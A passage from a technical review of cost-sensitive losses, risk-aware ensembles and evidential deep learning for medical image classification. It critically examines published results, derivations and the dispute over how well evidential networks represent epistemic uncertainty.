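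They tested the loss with a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a Vision Transformer (ViT-B16) on brain scans, photographs of skin lesions (ISIC 2018), and microscope images of breast (BreaKHis) and prostate (SICAPv2) tissue. Their main measure is the critical error rate, the share of malignant cases that the network places in the benign group. The table compares their loss with focal loss, the only baseline they report for all four datasets.

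| Dataset and network | Critical errors, focal loss | Critical errors, Risk-Calibrated Loss | Relative reduction | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, Risk-Calibrated Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.00% | none | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Brain, ViT-B16 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 50.0% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 2.95% | 2.36% | 20.0% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Breast, ViT-B16 | 0.89% | 0.59% | 33.3% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
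| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.07% | 6.23% | 31.3% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
| Prostate, ViT-B16 | 10.69% | 0.81% | 92.4% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.41% | 18.24% | 53.7% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin, ViT-B16 | 43.32% | 24.10% | 44.4% | 76.3% | 69.0% |

Critical errors fell by 20.0% to 92.4% in every case except ResNet-50 on brain scans, where it had already missed nothing. The smaller relative reductions may represent very few patients. The four breast-tissue rates are consistent with misses falling from 10 to 8 and from 3 to 2 among 339 malignant images, and the paper's tables don't report how much results varied between training runs. The largest reduction, on prostate tissue, came with a drop in accuracy of 13.3 percentage points. On breast tissue, the Vision Transformer's macro-F1 (a performance score averaged over the classes, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.259 to 0.101. With eight classes,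 a network that gave every image the same label could score up to 0.125.

Only for skin lesions with ResNet-50 does the paper report all the baselines.

| Loss | Critical error rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 39.09% | 0.649 |
| Label smoothing | 38.44% | 0.669 |
| Focal loss | 39.41% | 0.692 |
| Cross-entropy weighted by class rarity | 25.73% | 0.633 |
| Risk-Calibrated, α = 10, β = 10 | 32.57% | 0.650 |
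| Risk-Calibrated, α = 5, β = 20 | 18.24% | 0.595 |
| Risk-Calibrated, α = 1, β = 20 | 3.58% | 0.455 |

Risk-Calibrated Loss made 29% fewer critical errors than weighted cross-entropy, its closest competitor. But that baseline weighted classes by inverse frequency, not harm. A fairer comparison would have given every malignant class the same extra weight, around 20. The proposed setting also has the second-lowest macro-F1, above only the setting with α = 1, which labelled most images malignant, according to the paper.

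Missed malignancies fell from 121 patients with focal loss to 56, false alarms rose from 176 to 252, and confusions within a group fell from 113 to 109. At the costs of the running example, these changes would halve the total cost, from 6,226 to 3,052. However, the counts are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies. Total errors rose by 2%, from 410 to 417, but a fall in accuracy from 80.9% to 76.1% on one test set means 25% more errors.

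### What "risk-calibrated" outputs mean

The name suggests outputs that can be used to estimate costs. A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows that the loss does not encourage such outputs. Take two classes, a true probability of cancer q and an output p. If p is above 0.5, the top label is "cancer" and the expected loss is

−q log p − 5(1 − q) log(1 − p).

If p is below 0.5, the top label is "no cancer" and the expected loss is

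−20q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Each line is a class-weighted cross-entropy, so the earlier formula gives the p that minimizes it. For the first line, this is q/(q + 5(1 − q)), which is above 0.5 only if q exceeds 5/6, or about 0.833. For the second, it is 20q/(20q + 1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if q is less than 1/21, or about 0.048. When the true probability q is between these two values, the loss falls as p approaches 0.5 from either side, so the best output is right at the boundary.

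| True probability of cancer | Best output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 4% | 45% |
| 5% | just below 50% |
| 15% | just below 50% |
| 20% | just above 50% |
| 80% | just above 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 79% |

A woman at 20% and a woman at 80% would thus get practically the same output, and no later correction could separate them. The best label still depends on the costs. With α = 5 and β = 20, it changes from "no cancer" to "cancer" at q = 4/23, or about 17%, so the woman with a 10% probability of cancer is sent home. This is the threshold for a false alarm that costs 4 and a miss that costs 19, the amounts by which the two penalties exceed the multiplier of 1 for a correct label. To get the 1/51 threshold of the running example, a developer would need settings such as α = 2 and β = 51.

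In real training, a network uses the same parameters for every image and stops before it reaches the minimum, so its outputs may spread out around 0.5 and still rank patients usefully. The multiplier also jumps at the boundary, which the gradient does not reflect. For a woman whose true probability is between 4.8% and 83.3%, training pushes the output up whenever it is below 0.5 and down whenever it is above, so which side it ends up on may partly depend on chance. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report critical errors, macro-F1 and accuracy but no measure of calibration, so their experiments do not show how far actual outputs follow this pattern. Until calibration is measured, the outputs are best treated as labels, not probabilities.

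### Risk-aware ensembles

Alpizar Santana and colleagues trained specialist networks and combined them, rather than training one network to avoid all the high-risk errors. They first trained 30 ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and used their expert ratings and look-up tables to identify nine confusions with a risk above the tolerated level. For each confusion, they then trained 30 networks with extra weight on it, ten at each of the weights 2, 5 and 10. The method is meant to target particular pairs of classes, but the loss formula in the paper has only one weight per class. As printed, the formula could not penalise mistaking a bicycle for a motorbike more than mistaking it for a truck.

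The researchers picked 80 of these networks as candidates, eight for each of the nine confusions and eight ordinary ones. A genetic algorithm then searched for combinations with a high F1 score and a low residual risk, which is the total amount by which the nine confusions exceed the tolerated level. The algorithm started with random ensembles, kept the better ones, mixed and altered them, and repeated this over many generations. Each ensemble had a separate weight for every network and class, so a specialist could count for more on the class it handled well.

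| | Residual risk | F1 score | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4.84 | 0.790 | none |
| Ensemble of 2 | 1.02 | 0.821 | 2.3 hours |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.85 | 0.848 | 4.2 hours |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.23 | 0.855 | 13.2 hours |

The ensembles were much better than single networks on both measures, but the weighted loss may have contributed little. The specialists had an average residual risk of 5.45, slightly higher than the 5.17 of the ordinary networks. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy anyway, which tends to reduce high-cost errors too. The paper could have shown whether the specialists were worth training by comparing its ensembles with ten ordinary networks, or with the minimum-expected-cost rule applied to their average, but it makes neither comparison.

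### Costs in training or in the decision rule

The alternative to all these losses is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and apply the costs afterwards by moving the decision threshold. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that if the model can express the true probabilities, then with enough data this approach gives the lowest possible expected cost at every cost ratio. If the model cannot express them, the best model depends on the costs, and moving the threshold of one fixed model is not enough.

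Dmochowski and colleagues give an example with two overlapping clouds of points, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between them. The best line turns as the cost ratio changes, and the best lines at the two extremes, where almost all the cost is on one class, are at right angles to each other. Ordinary training finds a single line at 45 degrees, and changing the threshold shifts this line without turning it. The researchers prefer class-weighted training because, they argue, real models are usually too simple for their data.

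Research on decisions under uncertainty has since found a similar pattern. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares fitting a model before making decisions with choosing the model's parameters by the cost of the resulting decisions. If the model can express the truth and data are ample, fitting first is better: it is no more likely than the alternative to exceed any given amount of avoidable cost. This is because maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy, extracts as much information from the data as any method can in the long run. If the model cannot express the truth, the order reverses. The proofs require costs that vary smoothly with the decision, so they do not cover choices between labels.

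*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) covers problems closer to classification, in which the expected cost of a decision is a weighted sum of predicted quantities, as in the minimum-expected-cost rule. Hu, Kallus and Mao found that the avoidable cost shrinks significantly faster as data accumulate with the simple approach of fitting the predictive model first and then choosing the decision than with methods that train on the cost of decisions.

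A large neural network can express almost any pattern of probabilities, which favours ordinary training. But hospitals have limited data, and a small network on a portable device may be too simple for its task. Class weights have little effect once a large network gives nearly 100% probability to the right label of every training example, because all the losses are then close to zero, even if some are multiplied by 50.

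In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues compare the approaches on nine tabular datasets from fraud detection, marketing, customer retention and lending. Costs differ from case to case, for example with the size of a transaction. They measure savings, where 1 is a perfect classifier and 0 is no better than giving every case whichever single label costs least overall. The table shows their results for a neural network with one hidden layer, averaged over the datasets.

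| Training loss | Savings, 50% threshold | Savings, cost threshold | Savings, recalibrated, then cost threshold | Brier score before and after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Cost-weighted cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.16, 0.07 |
| Expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.07 |

Using the costs once, in either the loss weights or the decision threshold, saved about 0.40, while ignoring them saved 0.12. Using them in both places saved 0.13, losing almost all of the benefit. Recalibration restored most of the lost savings because it removed the distortion of the probabilities. The network trained on expected cost gave similar savings at either threshold, which would happen if most of its outputs were near 0% or 100%. Its poor Brier score before recalibration also suggests this.

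The exception was logistic regression, the simplest model in the study. It saved 0.36 with ordinary training and a cost threshold, and 0.38 when trained on expected cost. That fits the theory, since a model that can only draw a straight boundary benefits from fitting it to the right costs. The difference is small, though, and the study used nine tables of business records, with no images or deep networks.

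The image studies by Galdran and colleagues, Alpizar Santana and colleagues, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates all lack a baseline that applies the minimum-expected-cost rule to an ordinary network. This is a serious gap because the rule, like the new losses, trades false alarms for misses, but it requires no retraining. For skin lesions, one could have lowered the focal-loss network's threshold for malignancy until it also gave 252 false alarms, and then counted the misses. If there were about 56, a different threshold would have done as well as the new loss. If there were many more, the network trained with the new loss would have learned to separate malignant lesions better.

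Some evidence suggests that costs can help in training deep networks. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, start from a user who does not know the exact cost ratio and describes it with a probability distribution. They use the misclassification cost averaged over that distribution as the loss. A developer who thinks a miss is as bad as 30 to 80 false alarms could concentrate the distribution on thresholds between 1/81 and 1/31.

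If the decision at each cost ratio uses the matching threshold, the true probability is the best output for every ratio. Such a loss is therefore proper, unlike class-weighted cross-entropy, and still emphasizes the probabilities where decisions change. Ordinary cross-entropy belongs to the same family, consistent with Flores and colleagues' finding that it averages regret over all cost ratios. In Komisarenko and Kull's experiments, losses based on the beta distribution led to lower misclassification costs than cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. They also improved accuracy, squared error and the ranking of cases, so part of the gain may come from better training in general rather than from the cost information.

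## Evidential classifiers and the dispute over their uncertainty

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal gaps in what the networks have learned, but measuring it requires several networks. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in 2018, uses one network and one pass. The network outputs a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities, and a wide distribution should indicate high epistemic uncertainty. The method has become popular, but since 2022 several theorists have argued that the width depends mostly on a setting the developer chooses and hardly at all on how much the network has learned.

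### From logits to evidence

An evidential classifier has the same layers as an ordinary one up to the logits. Three steps then replace the softmax:

1. A function that never returns a negative number, such as the exponential, converts each logit into the evidence c(i) for class i.
2. Adding 1 to the evidence gives a parameter α(i) = c(i) + 1.
3. The parameters define a Dirichlet distribution, whose mean serves as the list of class probabilities.

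If α0 is the sum of the parameters, the probability of class i has mean m(i) and variance v(i):

m(i) = α(i) / α0

v(i) = m(i)(1 − m(i)) / (α0 + 1).

The evidence works like a count. With the classes "normal tissue", "benign lump" and "cancer", evidence of (3, 6, 16) is equivalent to having seen 25 similar scans, of which 16 showed cancer. The added 1s are a prior that treats every list of probabilities as equally likely before there is any evidence. In a cost-aware version of the method, the network learns these prior counts. The table compares evidence of (3, 6, 16) with evidence of (7, 7, 7), another example from Sensoy and colleagues, and with no evidence.

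| Evidence | Parameters | Mean probabilities | Standard deviations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 23.6 each |
| (7, 7, 7) | (8, 8, 8) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 9.4 each |
| (3, 6, 16) | (4, 7, 17) | 14%, 25%, 61% | 6.5, 8.0, 9.1 |

An ordinary classifier would give the same output in the first two cases. Here the standard deviation is smaller for evidence of (7, 7, 7), which indicates a scan known to be ambiguous, than for (0, 0, 0), which indicates a lack of evidence about the scan.

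In the two-class screening example, a woman for whom the network has no evidence gets a 50% probability of cancer, so the minimum-expected-cost rule flags her. The rule clears a woman only if her probability of cancer is below 1/51, which requires more than 49 units of evidence for "no cancer" even when there is none for cancer. Apart from this effect of the prior, the amount of evidence does not change the decision, because the rule uses only the mean. For example, 0 units of evidence for cancer and 8 for "no cancer" give a 10% probability of cancer with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 9 and 89 units, the probability is the same but the standard deviation is 3 points, and the rule flags the woman in both cases.

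### The training loss

The loss is the average squared error over all the lists of probabilities in the Dirichlet distribution. Let t(i) be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The average then splits into an error and a variance:

Σ (t(i) − m(i))² + Σ v(i), summing over all classes i.

Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. To calculate it, they reset the true class's parameter to 1 and measure how much the resulting Dirichlet distribution differs from the uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. If it started at full strength, the network's output for difficult examples could settle on the uniform distribution before the network could learn to classify them.

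The table gives the loss for a scan that shows cancer, the third class, with the penalty at full weight.

| Evidence | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (7, 7, 7) | 0.667 | 0.027 | 1.90 | 2.59 |
| (3, 6, 16) | 0.237 | 0.019 | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| (0, 0, 16) | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.03 |

Without the penalty, evidence of (7, 7, 7) would have a lower loss than no evidence (0.69 against 0.83), although it does nothing to identify the class. The penalty reverses that order. It is also severe, since (3, 6, 16) has twice the total loss of no evidence even though it ranks the right class first.

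### Fine-tuning and fusing trained networks

A developer can convert an existing classifier into an evidential one by changing its output function and training it a little longer with the evidential loss. Sensoy and colleagues did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, training each for ten more passes through its original data. They compared the entropy of the mean probabilities before and after the conversion.

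They measure uncertainty with a curve that shows, for each entropy value, the share of images with entropy at or below it. They divide the area under this curve by the maximum entropy, which is ln K for K classes. The result equals one minus the ratio of average to maximum entropy, so a smaller area means higher uncertainty. The table shows average entropy as a percentage of the maximum, calculated from their figures. The unfamiliar images for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came from CIFAR-100.

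| Network | Accuracy | Entropy, correct predictions | Entropy, errors | Entropy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.2% | 2.6 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | 94.8% | 4.7 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 75.1% | 15.1 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-100, tuned | 74.4% | 19.9 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet, original | 77.7% | 18.5 | 39.9 | 52.5 |
| ImageNet, tuned | 77.5% | 18.1 | 64.3 | 69.8 |

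Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset, while entropy rose sharply on errors and unfamiliar images. Entropy also rose slightly on correct predictions in the two CIFAR datasets, so a small part of the increase may come from less extreme probabilities overall. It did not rise on correct predictions in ImageNet, which is better evidence that tuning helped separate errors from correct predictions.

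A developer can also use evidence to combine classifiers that cover different classes. Joining their lists of Dirichlet parameters turns a ten-class and a hundred-class network into one classifier with 110 classes. Joining ordinary logits is less reliable, because adding 5 to every logit of one network leaves its own probabilities unchanged but favors its classes over the other network's. On the combined CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, the fused evidential networks reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for the fused originals. Temperature scaling before fusion did not improve the originals. If every image had gone to the network trained on its own dataset, accuracy would have been about 85%, so fusion still assigned many images to the wrong network's classes.

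Sensoy and colleagues also tested how well entropy distinguishes the classifiers' errors from their correct predictions, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. It rose from 0.323 for the original classifiers to 0.782 for the fused ones. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the 0.323 is odd. The original classifiers' errors had a higher average entropy than their correct predictions, which would usually give a value above 0.5.

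### Why high entropy on errors is not calibration

A calibrated network should make some of its errors with high confidence. If it makes 1,000 two-class predictions with 90% confidence, 100 of them should be wrong, and the entropy of those 100 is 47% of the maximum. Lowering every confidence to 60% would raise that figure to 97%. The network would then seem much better by the entropy test, although it would understate its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

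High entropy on errors helps find cases that need a second look, but it does not show whether the probabilities near the 2% threshold are accurate.

### What a label can reveal about uncertainty

The loss is the sum of an error term and a variance term. Multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by ten leaves the mean and the error unchanged but reduces the variance. Without the penalty, the network can therefore always lower the loss by adding more evidence, however few examples it has learned from.

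Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) generalise this argument with Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. A distribution concentrated on a single list of probabilities therefore never has a higher average loss than a wider one with the same mean. After three heads in ten coin tosses, complete certainty that the chance of heads is 30% gives the lowest loss, just as it would after 3,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

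The penalty prevents complete certainty, but its weight λ influences the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues require, at a minimum, that reported uncertainty fall as data accumulate and that the distribution shrink to the true probabilities with unlimited data. They argue that a weak penalty violates the first requirement and a strong penalty violates the second. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that part of the proof is wrong, because it treats the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, even a weak penalty rules out complete certainty. The argument from Jensen's inequality does not involve this entropy, so it still holds for the loss without a penalty.

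Bengs and colleagues also simulated coin tosses. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the best distribution ranged from 0 bits at λ = 0.00001 to 4.87 bits at λ = 10, compared with 9.97 bits for a uniform distribution. These results depend almost entirely on the ratio of λ to the number of tosses, as one would expect from a single penalty on the whole dataset. For example, the entropy was 6.53 bits both for λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and for λ = 10 with 10,000. The actual problem is worse than the simulation suggests, because evidential losses apply a penalty to every example, so more tosses would not narrow the distribution at all.

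In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could work. A suitable loss would have to be proper in a new sense, meaning that its expected value would be lowest when the model's output matches its belief about the probabilities, including its uncertainty about them.

The obstacle is that training supplies one label per case, and the probability of each label depends only on the mean of that belief. Suppose one model puts all its belief on a 50% probability that a woman has cancer, while another splits its belief equally between 1% and 99%. Both give the label "cancer" a 50% chance, so any reported distribution has the same expected loss under either belief, whatever the loss function. No loss function can therefore make each model's own belief the unique best distribution for it to report. A direct observation of the woman's probability would distinguish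 the two beliefs, but no dataset contains one.

The paper's formal theorem seems to claim more than this. It also rules out losses for which an honest report ties with other reports, under conditions that Bengs and colleagues say are not entirely exhaustive. But with two classes, the squared error of the mean probability satisfies the first condition and an honest report minimises it, so the theorem as stated seems to be false. The practical conclusion still holds, because that loss gives the same score to every distribution with the same mean and so does not encourage a model to report its uncertainty honestly.

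### What the learned evidence represents

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) defines a reference distribution that an evidential network's reported distribution should match. Obtaining it would involve drawing many new training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording the probability that each network gives to one scan. The reference is the distribution of those probabilities, and it narrows as the training sets grow.

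Jürgens and colleagues show that evidential losses fail in different ways depending on when they take the average. Some losses are computed from the average of the probabilities, so only the mean matters and the parameters are not identifiable. For example, (1, 9) and (10, 90) both give 10% and have the same loss, so training may end with either. The loss of Sensoy and colleagues instead computes the error for each list of probabilities and then averages the errors. Without a penalty, training with this loss leads to complete certainty, as in the coin example.

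A penalty makes training more stable in both cases, but Jürgens and colleagues prove that it amounts to setting a total budget of uncertainty for the training examples, with the size of the budget depending on λ. Their theorem shows only that some values of λ give the wrong distribution for some inputs, so a carefully chosen value might still work.

A simulation gives some reason to doubt it. The team used a two-class problem with one input and known probabilities. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they estimated the reference by training 100 ordinary networks on fresh datasets. Without a penalty, the distributions from the Sensoy type of loss were far too narrow. With a penalty, they were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs outside the training range. None of the six values of λ tested between 0 and 0.5 solved the problem.

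Shen and colleagues calculate what several of these networks learn when data are unlimited. For the common losses based on cross-entropy, the parameters approach

α(i) = 1 + q(i)/λ,

where q(i) is the true probability of class i. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. The total evidence for every familiar scan is 1/λ, or 100 if the developer sets λ to 0.01. The choice also affects the probabilities. A true cancer probability of 1% becomes 9.2% at λ = 0.1, 2.0% at λ = 0.01 and 1.1% at λ = 0.001.

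The loss of Sensoy and colleagues differs slightly because it penalises only the evidence for wrong classes. For two classes and a full-weight penalty, one can find the evidence that minimises the expected loss.

| True probability of cancer | Best evidence for cancer | Best evidence for no cancer | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | 0 | 49 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0 | 23.6 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 0 | 4.4 | 15.7% |
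| 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50% |

These values do not depend on the number of training scans either. The total evidence mainly reflects how ambiguous the label is, which is aleatoric uncertainty, though a reader would expect it to reflect epistemic uncertainty. A scan with an even chance of cancer therefore gets almost no evidence, even if the network has learned from a million like it.

The probabilities are also too high for screening, because the rule would clear only women whose true probability is below about 0.28%. As with focal loss, overfitting may partly offset this error in practice.

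Shen and colleagues trained networks with several evidential losses on datasets of different sizes. More data made the networks more accurate but hardly changed their estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the data, changed with λ.

The output can still be useful despite these findings. Jürgens and colleagues note that many tasks need only a ranking, for example of which images look least familiar, and that evidential networks often rank well. Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to energy-based detectors, which are trained to give large total outputs on familiar images and small ones on unfamiliar images. In their tests on CIFAR-10, smaller values of λ always improved detection of unfamiliar images. That fits the comparison, because a smaller λ raises the target for familiar images and so widens the gap. The best setting for detection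 therefore also makes the network look more certain about all familiar images.

### Attempts at repair

One proposed remedy ties the evidence to the density of the training data. Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, set

α(i) = 1 + N(i) × d(i),

where N(i) is the number of training examples of class i and d(i) is the density of that class's examples around the new scan's features. If 10,000 healthy scans have a density of 0.01 at that point, the evidence for "no cancer" is 100. It drops towards zero far from the training data, and doubling the data should double it. However, posterior networks train with one of the losses whose best total evidence is 1/λ. Training can cancel the effect of more data by spreading the features out, which lowers their density. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, these networks had no clear advantage over simpler evidential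 classifiers, and the density estimates could work badly even when the number of features was moderate.

Belief matching derives its loss from variational inference, which gives the method a Bayesian justification. It starts from a uniform prior over a scan's class probabilities and updates it with that scan's label, but it does this separately for every training scan. At λ = 1, each scan ends up with a total evidence of one, as though the network had been trained on only that scan, whereas proper Bayesian learning would combine information from all similar scans. Shen and colleagues prove that this loss is equivalent to the posterior-network loss, and also to the loss of an earlier method, reverse prior networks, if that method trains without unfamiliar images. Under that condition, all three methods have the same fixed target despite their different justifications.

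Fine-tuning an existing network, as Sensoy and colleagues did, saves computation but keeps the evidential loss, so it is open to the same objections.

A more promising approach returns to using several networks during training. Shen and colleagues trained networks on different random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, a method they call bootstrap distillation. Earlier methods do the same with a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. The evidential network learns from lists of probabilities instead of single labels, which removes the obstacle that Bengs and colleagues identified.

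A simple way to fit the Dirichlet distribution is to match the mean and variance of the networks' predictions, which gives

α0 = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Suppose five networks give a woman cancer probabilities of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. The parameters of the Dirichlet distribution fitted to these predictions add up to about 450. If the networks give 2%, 5%, 10%, 13% and 20%, the mean is still 10% but the sum is only about 22. Shen and colleagues fit the distribution by maximum likelihood instead, but the sum still measures agreement between the networks. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) also base their Dirichlet distributions on an ensemble.

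On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Shen and colleagues compared nine methods at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong predictions. Distillation from an ensemble or from networks trained on subsets of the data (the bootstrap version) did best overall, with the clearest lead on CIFAR-100. The bootstrap version's uncertainty also fell as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. A hospital still needs only one pass per scan, but the developer has to train all the original networks first, so the method loses much of the computational advantage that made evidential learning attractive. It can also reproduce the original networks' errors, since they may all agree on a wrong answer for an unfamiliar scan.

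### Epistemic calibration

The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues is available only in simulations, where researchers can draw as many training sets as they need. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion that uses ordinary labelled cases. It applies to two-class models that produce a distribution over probabilities, for example through the members of an ensemble. Such a model has epistemic calibration if, among all cases that receive the same distribution, the frequency of the positive class equals the mean of that distribution.

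Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups cases by the mean prediction alone. Suppose an ensemble gives each of 2,000 women a mean cancer probability of 1.5%. Its members agree about 1,000 of the women, of whom 0.5% have cancer, and disagree about the other 1,000, of whom 2.5% do. The ensemble has ordinary calibration, because 1.5% of all the women have cancer, but not epistemic calibration. The rule clears everyone, and the misclassification cost for the second group is 1,250. Flagging that group would have reduced it to 975.

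Hoarau restates the criterion in terms of variance. The average squared difference between the observed frequency and the members' predictions should equal the variance of those predictions. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) is the average gap between these two quantities across groups of cases in which the members give similar predictions.

The restatement tests only whether the mean prediction is calibrated within the group, not whether the reported variance has the right size. The average squared difference always equals (r − m)² plus the variance, where m is the mean prediction, so the variance cancels and leaves only (r − m)², the squared calibration error of the mean. Two members that give 9% and 11% pass the test if 10% of the women have cancer, and so do two that give 1% and 19%. A calibrated network with no spread would also pass. The test can reveal when disagreement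 carries information that the mean has missed, as in the example, but it cannot show whether a model reports the right amount of epistemic uncertainty.

Hoarau tested six methods that fit the definition and three that measure distance or density. These three needed an artificial distribution around their predictions, so Hoarau included them only as illustrations. The data were images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, which an auxiliary network first compressed. Each dataset provided ten two-class problems, each separating one class from the rest.

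MNIST was too easy to separate the methods. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units, had the lowest EECE. The deep ensemble and the Laplace approximation came next, followed by Bayesian logistic regression, which varied most between problems. Random forests (collections of decision trees) had the highest EECE of the six. The three illustrative methods did worse than all six, as Hoarau expected.

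The ranking depends on the task. On an artificial dataset of two overlapping clouds of points, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated by this criterion, because a straight line separates the clouds about as well as any boundary can. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of ensemble members, so large ensembles require a lot of data or coarse groups. Hoarau did not test an evidential classifier. A low EECE would show that such a classifier's mean probabilities are reliable at each level of evidence, which would help a hospital with a 2% threshold. However, a network could achieve a low EECE even if its evidence totals were all ten times too high.

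## Evidential classifiers trained with a cost matrix

An evidential classifier adds one prior count per class to its evidence, so it treats all classes as equally likely when it has no evidence about a scan. That is a poor default if some errors are far more harmful than others. In 2020, Sensoy and colleagues proposed shifting the prior counts towards the labels that do less harm when wrong. They turned the idea into a training method in 2021 and developed two further versions in 2024. In the team's experiments, all three versions made errors with much lower misclassification costs. However, the prior counts are too small to change a decision when there is a lot of evidence, and the team never compared the method with the minimum-expected-cost rule.

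### Moving the prior counts

The cost-aware version has a second output layer, or head, which shares the rest of the network with the evidence head. With K classes, the new head redistributes the K prior counts for each input:

γ(i) = K × softmax(Wg + b)(i),

where g is the list of features that feeds the logits, and W and b are the parameters of the new head. The counts γ(i) always add up to K. If c(i) is the evidence for class i, the probability of class i becomes

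p(i) = (c(i) + γ(i)) / (K + Σ c(j)), summing over all classes j.

For three classes, a softmax output of (0.033, 0.3, 0.667) changes the prior counts from (1, 1, 1) to (0.1, 0.9, 2). An input with no evidence then gets probabilities of 3%, 30% and 67% instead of 33% each. The screening example has two prior counts, and a well-trained head should assign both to "cancer" when a scan is doubtful. A woman whose scan gives one unit of evidence for "no cancer" and none for "cancer" then gets a 67% probability of cancer instead of 33%, so the classifier flags her.

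### Pignistic probabilities

Sensoy and colleagues call the p(i) pignistic probabilities, a term from the transferable belief model that Smets and Kennes set out in 1994. "Pignistic" comes from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) explains that the model separates belief from decision. Some belief, or mass, can be assigned to a set of classes without being divided among them. To act, the decision-maker splits the mass of each set equally among its members. If 10% of the mass is on "cancer", 50% on "no cancer" and 40% on the set containing both, the pignistic probability of cancer is 30%.

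The decision-maker uses misclassification costs only after this calculation, to compute expected costs from the probabilities. Smets (2005) justifies the transformation by a linearity requirement and argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept that requirement.

An ordinary evidential classifier already produces pignistic probabilities in this sense. Let c(i)/(K + Σ c(j)) be the mass on class i, and K/(K + Σ c(j)) the mass that the evidence leaves undivided. This undivided mass is the vacuity, which Hofman and colleagues use to measure these classifiers' epistemic uncertainty. Splitting it equally among the classes gives (c(i) + 1)/(K + Σ c(j)), which is the ordinary mean. Sensoy and colleagues instead split it according to cost, so their pignistic probabilities combine how likely a class is with how low the cost of assigning its label is. A hospital that applied the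 2% threshold to these probabilities would count the costs twice, as it would with a class-weighted network.

### Three ways to train the prior

When the true class is y, the expected cost of drawing a label from the pignistic probabilities is

Σ R(y,i)(c(i) + γ(i)) / (K + Σ c(j)), with the first sum over all predicted classes i.

The three methods use this formula in different ways.

**riskEDL** trains both heads together. It adds the numerator of the expected cost, weighted by κ, to the evidential loss and drops the denominator. Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2021), in *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers*, explain that the full formula would reward evidence for low-cost wrong classes whenever the network cannot find the right one. Suppose that in a three-class problem one wrong class costs 1 and the other costs 50, the evidence is 2 for the high-cost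 class and 0 elsewhere, and each class has one prior count. The expected cost is 151/5, or 30.2. Adding ten units of evidence for the low-cost wrong class reduces it to 161/15, or 10.7. The same change raises the numerator from 151 to 161, so using the numerator alone penalizes each unit of evidence for a wrong class in proportion to that class's cost.

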